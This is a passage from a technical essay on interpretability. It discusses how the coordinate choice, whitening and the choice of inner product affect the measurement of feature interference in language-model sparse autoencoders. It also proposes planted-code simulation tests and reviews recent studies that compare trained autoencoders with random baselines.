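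*Linear Transformations and Restricted Isometry Property* (Ying and Zou, 2009) bounds the change. If A stretches squared lengths by factors between σ_min and σ_max, then the squared length of any combination of k columns lies between σ_min(1 − δ_k) and σ_max(1 + δ_k) times the sum of its squared coefficients. If the constant for sets of 2k columns starts at 0.1, then for these bounds to guarantee that it stays below 0.414 after the best overall rescaling, A may stretch no direction more than about 1.4 times as much as another. Whitening a model with rogue dimensions would far exceed that limit.

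### Why the coordinates still matter for noise and simple readouts

If an invertible map never changes which inputs are recoverable, it may seem that the angles in any one set of coordinates are irrelevant. That would be true for a decoder with unlimited computing power and hidden states without error. A plain dot product is different. In the transformed coordinates it gives

(Aw_i) · (Ah) = w_i · (AᵀAh)

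which is the same as keeping the original coordinates and reading feature i with the probe AᵀAw_i instead of w_i. Changing the coordinates therefore amounts to choosing a different linear readout. In the example above, multiplying the first coordinate by 30 multiplies the probe's first entry by 900. The probe then measures little except the coordinate that all the features share.

Up to scale, whitening gives the probe with the lowest output variance among all probes that return exactly 1 from feature i at strength 1. This probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹w_i, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and applying it is equivalent to taking a dot product with w_i in whitened coordinates. If feature i is uncorrelated with the others, the probe also minimises the combined variance of interference and noise. For example, if a nuisance feature has a standard deviation of 20 and a cosine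 of 0.1 with w_i, a plain dot product picks up an error of 2 from it. The whitened probe avoids almost all of this error and loses only about 1% of w_i's squared length.

Avoiding overlap amplifies noise considerably when the overlap is large. A probe that ignores a component shared by all the feature directions multiplies noise by 1/√(1 − a), where a is the cosine between any two of the directions. If a = 0.9, this factor is 3.2, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, that noise alone would cause about 900 false positives among 16,384 features. The plain dot product would have almost no false positives from noise, but each active feature would add 0.9 to the reading of every other feature.

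Vompa shows that the variances of noise and interference add to give the total error. A map that removes interference is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less noise variance than the interference variance it removes. Neither the raw nor the whitened cosines are enough to determine this, because it depends on the noise level. In a trained model, that noise includes rounding, features missing from the dictionary, and errors in the estimated directions.

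Errors in the estimated directions cause the most trouble, because whitening can make a badly estimated dictionary look ideal. Suppose hidden states have standard deviation 1 along half of the dimensions and 0.01 along the other half, and a unit decoder direction lies in the first half except for a random error of length 0.05 in the second. Whitening multiplies the second half by 100 relative to the first, so the error grows to length 5 and makes up 96% of the squared length. Two such directions with a true cosine of 0.5 would have a whitened cosine of about 0.02. This low value comes from the random errors and is almost no evidence about the features. Adding a small constant to the eigenvalues of Σ before whitening limits the amplification, and the constant should be at least as large as the noise variance.

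Whitening can still help train an autoencoder. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without it. Whitening raised the average accuracy of classifiers limited to a single unit from 0.757 to 0.812 for ReLU autoencoders and from 0.754 to 0.809 for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of units. But the share of variance explained fell from 0.813 to 0.772 for the ReLU autoencoders and from 0.837 to 0.794 for the others. On a test of removing misleading associations, only the ReLU version improved significantly.

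Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction got worse because whitening gives equal importance to noisy directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so noisy directions carry no extra weight in that error. Whitening also changes the relative sizes of the coefficients, which affects the sparsity penalty and the choice of active units, and it changes the course of training. The classifier results are encouraging, but they don't show that the whitened directions are closer to the model's own. A researcher should map the decoder directions back to the original coordinates before comparing them with those of an ordinary autoencoder.

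### Whether the Euclidean inner product is arbitrary

All the cosines so far use the ordinary dot product, or Euclidean inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives no reason to prefer it. Let e_i be the output vector of token i, h the final hidden state, and A any invertible matrix. If we replace every e_i with Ae_i and h with the inverse transpose of A times h, every token's score stays the same. The training loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it stays the same too, although the angles between token vectors may be completely different.

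They propose to choose the inner product by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as the language of a word and the gender it refers to can. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all causally separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice to a family with d free parameters, and they pick the simplest member,

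⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(e)⁻¹ v

where Cov(e) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the output matrix.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and found that most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. To their surprise, most causally separable pairs were also perpendicular under the Euclidean inner product, though the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many others. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning but the Euclidean one did not, which they suggest is because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output. More recent work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), still builds on the causal inner product.

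Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost any directions nearly perpendicular. They repeated the analysis from a follow-up paper by Park and colleagues, which had found that directions for categories such as "animal" and "mammal" have a regular geometry after whitening. They found the same geometry for categories made of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for real categories in an untrained output matrix. Words for joy had almost no component along the direction for sadness, although one might expect a negative component.

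The reason is clearest when the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, so any invented system of categories will satisfy the predicted relations. With a larger vocabulary, the relations hold approximately, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues conclude that whitened cosines are evidence only if they are clearly smaller than the random level of about 1/√d.

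Park and colleagues did find some structure that random directions lack. Related concepts, such as different verb endings or pairs of languages, had large inner products. But part of this may also result from how the differences are computed. The differences from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept", so they have a cosine of 0.5 even when all three token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The controls with random categories are therefore more informative than the large inner products themselves.

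The objection is partly right for recovery. Yao and colleagues show that how far it applies depends on where in the model we measure cosine similarity. Inside an attention head, we can transform all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing any attention score. This can change the cosines between keys even though the model computes the same function. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer such transformations, but still enough to change the angles. A memory-saving method that discards keys by their cosine similarity could therefore discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute exactly the same function.

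This freedom inside the attention heads does not affect the hidden states between layers. Most models divide each hidden state by a Euclidean measure of its length before a layer uses it, so stretching the space arbitrarily would generally change the model's output. Euclidean geometry therefore matters to the computation, but the dot product with w_i is not necessarily the best way to read feature i. The causal inner product does not settle this either, because Park and colleagues derive it from output tokens and do not apply it to intermediate layers.

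Measuring interference between features doesn't require choosing an inner product. If a probe v_i reads feature i, the interference from feature j depends on v_i · w_j, where w_j is the direction of feature j. An invertible map A changes w_j to Aw_j, and the probe that gives the same readings becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀv_i, so every v_i · w_j stays the same. The dot products between an autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions therefore measure interference in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates. The length of the probe does depend on them, so the effect of noise needs a separate estimate.

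The table below lists which quantities each kind of map leaves unchanged. The entries for cosines, effective dimensions and reconstruction error follow Yao and colleagues.

| Quantity | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark, and so uniqueness without noise | same | same | same |
| Dot products between probes and feature directions | same | same | same, if the probes change with the directions |
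| Cosines between feature directions, and so coherence | same | same | can change |
| Restricted isometry constant, with unit-length columns | same | same | can change |
| Effective dimensions of centred hidden states | same | same | can change |
| Squared reconstruction error | same | changes | can change |

### A decision procedure

1. Measure the mean cosine of the hidden states without the first position, then subtract the mean and compare the variance along the mean direction with the variance along other directions. If it is no larger than typical, treat the cone as a constant offset and ignore it when judging the dictionary.
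2. If the variance along the mean direction is large, check whether a single coordinate or an always-active unit explains it. If neither does, compute the average cosine between decoder directions, weighted by how often each unit is active. For a mean cosine c between hidden states and k active features of similar strength, a dictionary that causes the whole cone should have an average of about c/(k(1 − c)).
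3. Choose the statistic that matches the readout. For plain dot products, use the uncentred cosines between decoder directions. For trained probes or an encoder, use the dot products between probes and decoder directions, together with the lengths of the probes. For an iterative decoder with little noise, use the lowest coherence that any invertible map achieves.
4. After any whitening, apply the same procedure to random directions or to an untrained copy of the model, and count only the difference as evidence.
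5. If the dictionary meets the limit for the expected number of active features, recovery should work to the extent that the estimated directions are accurate. If it doesn't, the angles leave the question open, and only a direct test of recovery can answer it.

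## Testing recovery directly

When the angles between decoder directions are not enough to determine whether features can be recovered, a simulation can help. A researcher can treat the measured decoder directions as the true W, generate sparse inputs, compute the resulting hidden states, and count how many of the active features a decoder finds. Unlike with real text, the researcher knows which features are active in every input.

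### The planted-code test

1. Take the decoder directions, drop the dead units and scale the rest to length 1.
2. Generate many lists of coefficients x, or codes, with realistic frequencies, sizes and co-occurrence.
3. Compute h = Wx and add noise.
4. Decode h with each readout of interest, such as plain dot products, the autoencoder's own encoder (after adding back the decoder's constant) and orthogonal matching pursuit. Set any thresholds on a separate batch of codes.
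5. Score the supports and the coefficients separately.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the same codes and noise but random directions of the same shape.

The easiest source of codes is the autoencoder itself, which produces one for every token of real text. These codes have realistic statistics, but they may make the test too easy. If the encoder never activates two similar units together, the codes will not include that difficult case.

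A generator avoids this problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) draws correlated normal variables, one per feature, and turns a feature on when its variable exceeds a threshold that gives the desired frequency. Each active feature then gets a random size. A child feature such as "golden retriever" stays on only if its parent, "dog", is on, and at most one of several mutually exclusive siblings stays on. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. To test a particular decoder, a researcher would replace these settings with frequencies, sizes and correlations recorded from text.

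The autoencoder's reconstruction error gives a rough noise level. If the autoencoder explains 85% of the variance and 50 features are active at strength 1, the sum of their directions has a squared length of about 50, and the unexplained part about 8.8. Spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, that is a standard deviation of 0.06 in each direction. With 16,384 random directions and a threshold of 0.5, this noise raises false positives for plain dot products from about 6 per input to about 14. Without noise, a dictionary whose mean squared cosine is 20% above the random value would give about 16. Because noise and learned angles can add similar numbers of false positives, both dictionaries need the same noise. Real reconstruction errors also contain features that the dictionary lacks, so adding saved errors is more realistic than adding random noise.

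Precision, recall and F1 are better scores for supports than accuracy, because a decoder that never reports any feature is still about 99.7% accurate when 50 of 16,384 features are active. Precision is the share of reported features that are active, recall is the share of active features that the decoder reports, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the example with random directions, F1 is about 0.95 without noise and 0.87 with it. Computing these scores separately for common and rare features is also useful. The natural score for coefficients is their error on the active features, relative to the coefficients' true size.

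The scoring code also needs checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an oracle that returns the true directions and activities, along with autoencoders deliberately damaged with random weights or a shuffled decoder. A score is not measuring recovery if it does not clearly separate the oracle from the damaged autoencoders.

### Assigning a loss to the learned angles

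If the measured directions score worse than the random ones, the learned angles are responsible, since nothing else differs. Two more controls help explain the loss. Random directions with the same second-moment matrix as the measured ones keep the uneven spread but lose the unusually close pairs. Shuffling the measured directions among features of similar frequency keeps every angle but breaks the link between how similar two features' directions are and how often those features occur together.

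Suppose F1 is 0.95 for random directions, 0.91 for the measured directions in shuffled order, and 0.85 for the measured directions in their original order. The angles alone then lower F1 by 0.04, and the overlap between features that occur together lowers it by another 0.06. If that overlap produces constructive interference, the original order could instead give a higher F1 than the shuffled order.

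The test assumes that the measured dictionary is correct. The autoencoder may have created duplicate units, which could cause a poor score. It may also have learned almost nothing and still score well, because its directions would be nearly random.

The published simulations do not fill this gap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), Vompa, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso all draw their true directions at random. None of the four runs the test on the measured Gram matrix of a large model, so their results describe decoders and training methods, not how the angles in a language model affect recovery.

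### Inferring codes and learning directions

Recovery can fail because the decoder infers the wrong codes with a good dictionary, or because the dictionary is wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* separates these failures by giving the decoder FISTA either the true directions or learned ones. FISTA is a fast iterative method that minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

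The experiments also test new combinations of features. One chosen feature occurs only with features from one half of the dictionary in training, and only with features from the other half in testing. The classifier has to decide whether the chosen feature is above 0.5, and would fail in testing if it relied on the features that occurred with the chosen feature in training.

When given the true directions, FISTA solved the task at every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 features. Its classification accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97. The average correlation between true and inferred coefficients was at least 0.95 in this comparison, though the paper's conclusion gives a looser bound of 0.83.

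Learning the directions was much harder. A classical method that alternates between inferring codes and updating the dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.92 with up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. At 10,000 features, its correlation with the true coefficients fell to about 0.3. Sparse autoencoders also learned poor directions, and replacing their encoder with FISTA barely helped. In a small problem, 1,000 samples raised the classical method's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, but more data did not close the gap for the autoencoders.

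This is good evidence that learning the directions is the bottleneck, at least when the true directions are random. To check whether this also holds for a measured dictionary, a researcher can train a new autoencoder on the planted hidden states and compare its directions with the planted ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark supports the same conclusion. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best autoencoders peaked at about 0.88. A one-step readout could therefore find these features, so the angles between features do not explain the autoencoders' lower scores. The autoencoders had only 4,096 units for 16,384 features, which encourages them to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that autoencoders for language models are also narrower than the true dictionary.

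Korznikov and colleagues removed that handicap. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, activated an average of 20 features independently, and trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of units active for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

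TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to learn the directions, so the other three failed in training. But the simulation has unusually many active features per dimension. Twenty in 100 dimensions is the same proportion as 460 in 2,304. By the estimate d = 2k ln(n/k), recovering such codes would take about 200 dimensions even with a known dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic simulation would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Correlations would make recovery harder, but a realistic simulation would also have fewer active features per dimension, which would make it easier.

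The ranking of the architectures varies between studies too. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the same four types on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. TopK recovered the directions best, with an average nearest cosine of 0.64 at 20 active units, and Matryoshka recovered them worst, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among the five types they trained, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups matched directions slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain why Matryoshka was best in one study and worst in the other. Training details probably matter as much as the architecture.

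In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyse an autoencoder without constants whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. If no two true directions have a positive cosine, the correct dictionary minimises the reconstruction error and recovers every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. They conclude that autoencoders generally fail outside this limit.

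Their examples support a weaker conclusion. One uses the three directions at 120 degrees from the first section, with amounts 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. But the amounts 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same hidden state, so no decoder could determine which amounts were the original ones. The autoencoder's mistake is missing this sparser answer. In their other example, two features with opposite directions are both active and mostly cancel, which no decoder could undo. The analysis also leaves out the constants that let an encoder ignore small interference, so it does not show that practical autoencoders need inputs with only one active feature.

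### What good reconstruction shows

When n is larger than d, many different codes produce the same hidden state. Even perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an encoder found the right code unless the dictionary is correct and the true and inferred codes are both sparse enough to be unique.

With a large enough dictionary, even random directions reconstruct fairly well. Take a unit vector h that has no relation to the dictionary, choose the k directions with the largest dot products c_i, and use those dot products as coefficients. Let S = Σ c_i². The sum Σ c_i w_i has dot product S with h. Its squared length is about S + S², because the chosen directions are nearly perpendicular apart from the component along h that they share. After the best overall rescaling, the sum explains a share of h equal to

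S² / (S + S²) = S / (1 + S)

In Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, with the 20 best of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, S is about 1.6 and the share is about 0.6. The three autoencoders that recovered almost nothing explained about 0.67 of the variance, which is barely better than random directions would do on random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues say that people would normally consider 0.67 reasonably strong.

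Explained variance can also be uninformative when it is very high. Vompa trained several autoencoders on Qwen3-4B, all of which explained about 99.9% of the variance. Substituting their reconstructions for the real hidden states still raised the language model's loss, by amounts ranging from 0.04 to 0.13. Massive activations could explain this, since a few huge values can account for nearly all the variance while the model's predictions depend on much smaller ones.

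Poor reconstruction is more informative than good reconstruction. If a dictionary cannot reproduce the hidden states at a realistic sparsity, either the dictionary is missing something or the encoder is using it badly.

### Iterative and one-step encoders

Two recent autoencoders replace the one-step encoder with an iterative one. Costa and colleagues' 2025 MP-SAE works like orthogonal matching pursuit but does not refit the coefficients of units it has already selected. Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from a one-step estimate, computes the residual, adjusts all the coefficients together and keeps the k largest, so it can drop an incorrectly selected unit.

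Vompa compares both with a one-step TopK encoder on 1,024 random directions in 128 dimensions. It reports that iterative refinement identified the active directions beyond the limits of linear readouts. The table gives results on real hidden states, with 32 active units. CLIP is an image model.

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
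| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative methods, MP-SAE and IHT-SAE, clearly beat the one-step encoder. On the language model, only MP-SAE does, and 16 steps of IHT-SAE make the loss worse. Vompa attributes this to the few very large coefficients in language models, which MP-SAE can subtract first.

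On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, MP-SAE had the best reconstruction, measured by variance explained, but recovered features poorly. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, MP-SAE explained more variance but its recovery scores fell. They conclude that it exploits chance overlaps between directions, choosing units that happen to fit the hidden state instead of the units for the features that are present.

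The two simulations may conflict because Vompa's autoencoders had as many units as there were features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's had a quarter as many. If most features have no unit of their own, a more flexible encoder has more ways to approximate those features with units for other features. A planted-code test could check this by deleting part of the dictionary before decoding.

On real hidden states, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found a small advantage for iterative coding. With 16,384 units on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight tasks using codes from the classical iterative method, 94.6% using codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% using the raw hidden states. These tasks contain no held-out combinations of features, so they do not test the case where, by the paper's argument, iterative coding should help most.

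### Random decoders on real hidden states

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether common benchmarks can at least distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on Gemma 2 2B and restricted what training could change in one of three ways. They froze the decoder directions at random values, kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its starting direction at or above 0.8, or froze a random encoder.

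The table shows BatchTopK results for layer 12 with 160 active units. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use only the one or five units most related to a concept. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test replaces some of a token's unit activations with those from another token. For example, an edit might aim to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer for the language Parisians speak. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5.

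| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe, one unit | Probe, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random with the hidden states' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

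The decoder kept near its initial weights scored 0.88 on a test of whether a short description of a unit predicts when that unit is active, and the fully trained decoder scored 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but for each metric they use whichever baseline scores best, and no single baseline does well on all of them. A uniformly random decoder explains 0.43 of the variance, close to the 0.41 or so that the S/(1 + S) formula predicts for vectors with no structure. The random decoder's editing score is only 0.06 above that of an edit that does nothing, compared with 0.22 for the trained autoencoder.

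The baseline that comes closest overall keeps the decoder near its random start, but its directions can still move toward true features. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f, where r is the random start and f is a true feature direction perpendicular to it, satisfies this constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. A random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.02. If four units learned the same feature in this way and were equally active, their sum would have a cosine of 0.83 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any unit, meaning at a cosine of 0.8 or more, is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this does not show that the units learned nothing.

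The single-unit probing result is harder to dismiss. A frozen random decoder scores 0.692, close to the trained decoder's 0.721. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the decoder directions are right.

### The case for trained dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluation methods, not rejecting sparse autoencoders. In their tests, fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher on single-unit probing in 21 of them and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so a non-significant difference does not show that the two versions are equal.

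The editing comparisons at the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, are inconclusive. Fully trained autoencoders score between 0.51 and 0.53 there and the restricted ones between 0.48 and 0.52, so hardly any of them edit facts successfully.

Another possible defence is that groups of units represent features even if single units do not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the best restricted versions trail by only 3 to 8% on five-unit probes. They add that people label and edit units one at a time, so a dictionary whose units worked only in groups would not support the usual applications.

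Chess provides better evidence for trained dictionaries because the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) of a transformer trained on move transcripts. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised transformer. The scores depend on which pieces the test includes. Dictionaries at layer 1 scored 0.52 when it included pieces still on their starting squares and 0.01 when it did not. Still, the large gap between the trained and random transformers at the best layers shows that autoencoders can find information that the model learned. Shi and colleagues also report that frozen random dictionaries do worse when a test requires controlling a model's behaviour on a specific task with only a few edits.

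Agreement between training runs can show how much of a decoder direction is left over from its random start. If two runs both learn 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts true feature, the matching directions have a cosine of only 0.36. The matched Gemma Scope units described earlier had a much higher median cosine of 0.854, but that figure covers only units that were each other's nearest neighbours, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. It would make sense for a planted-code test to report results separately for units that reappear across runs, since their angles are the most likely to reflect the language model.
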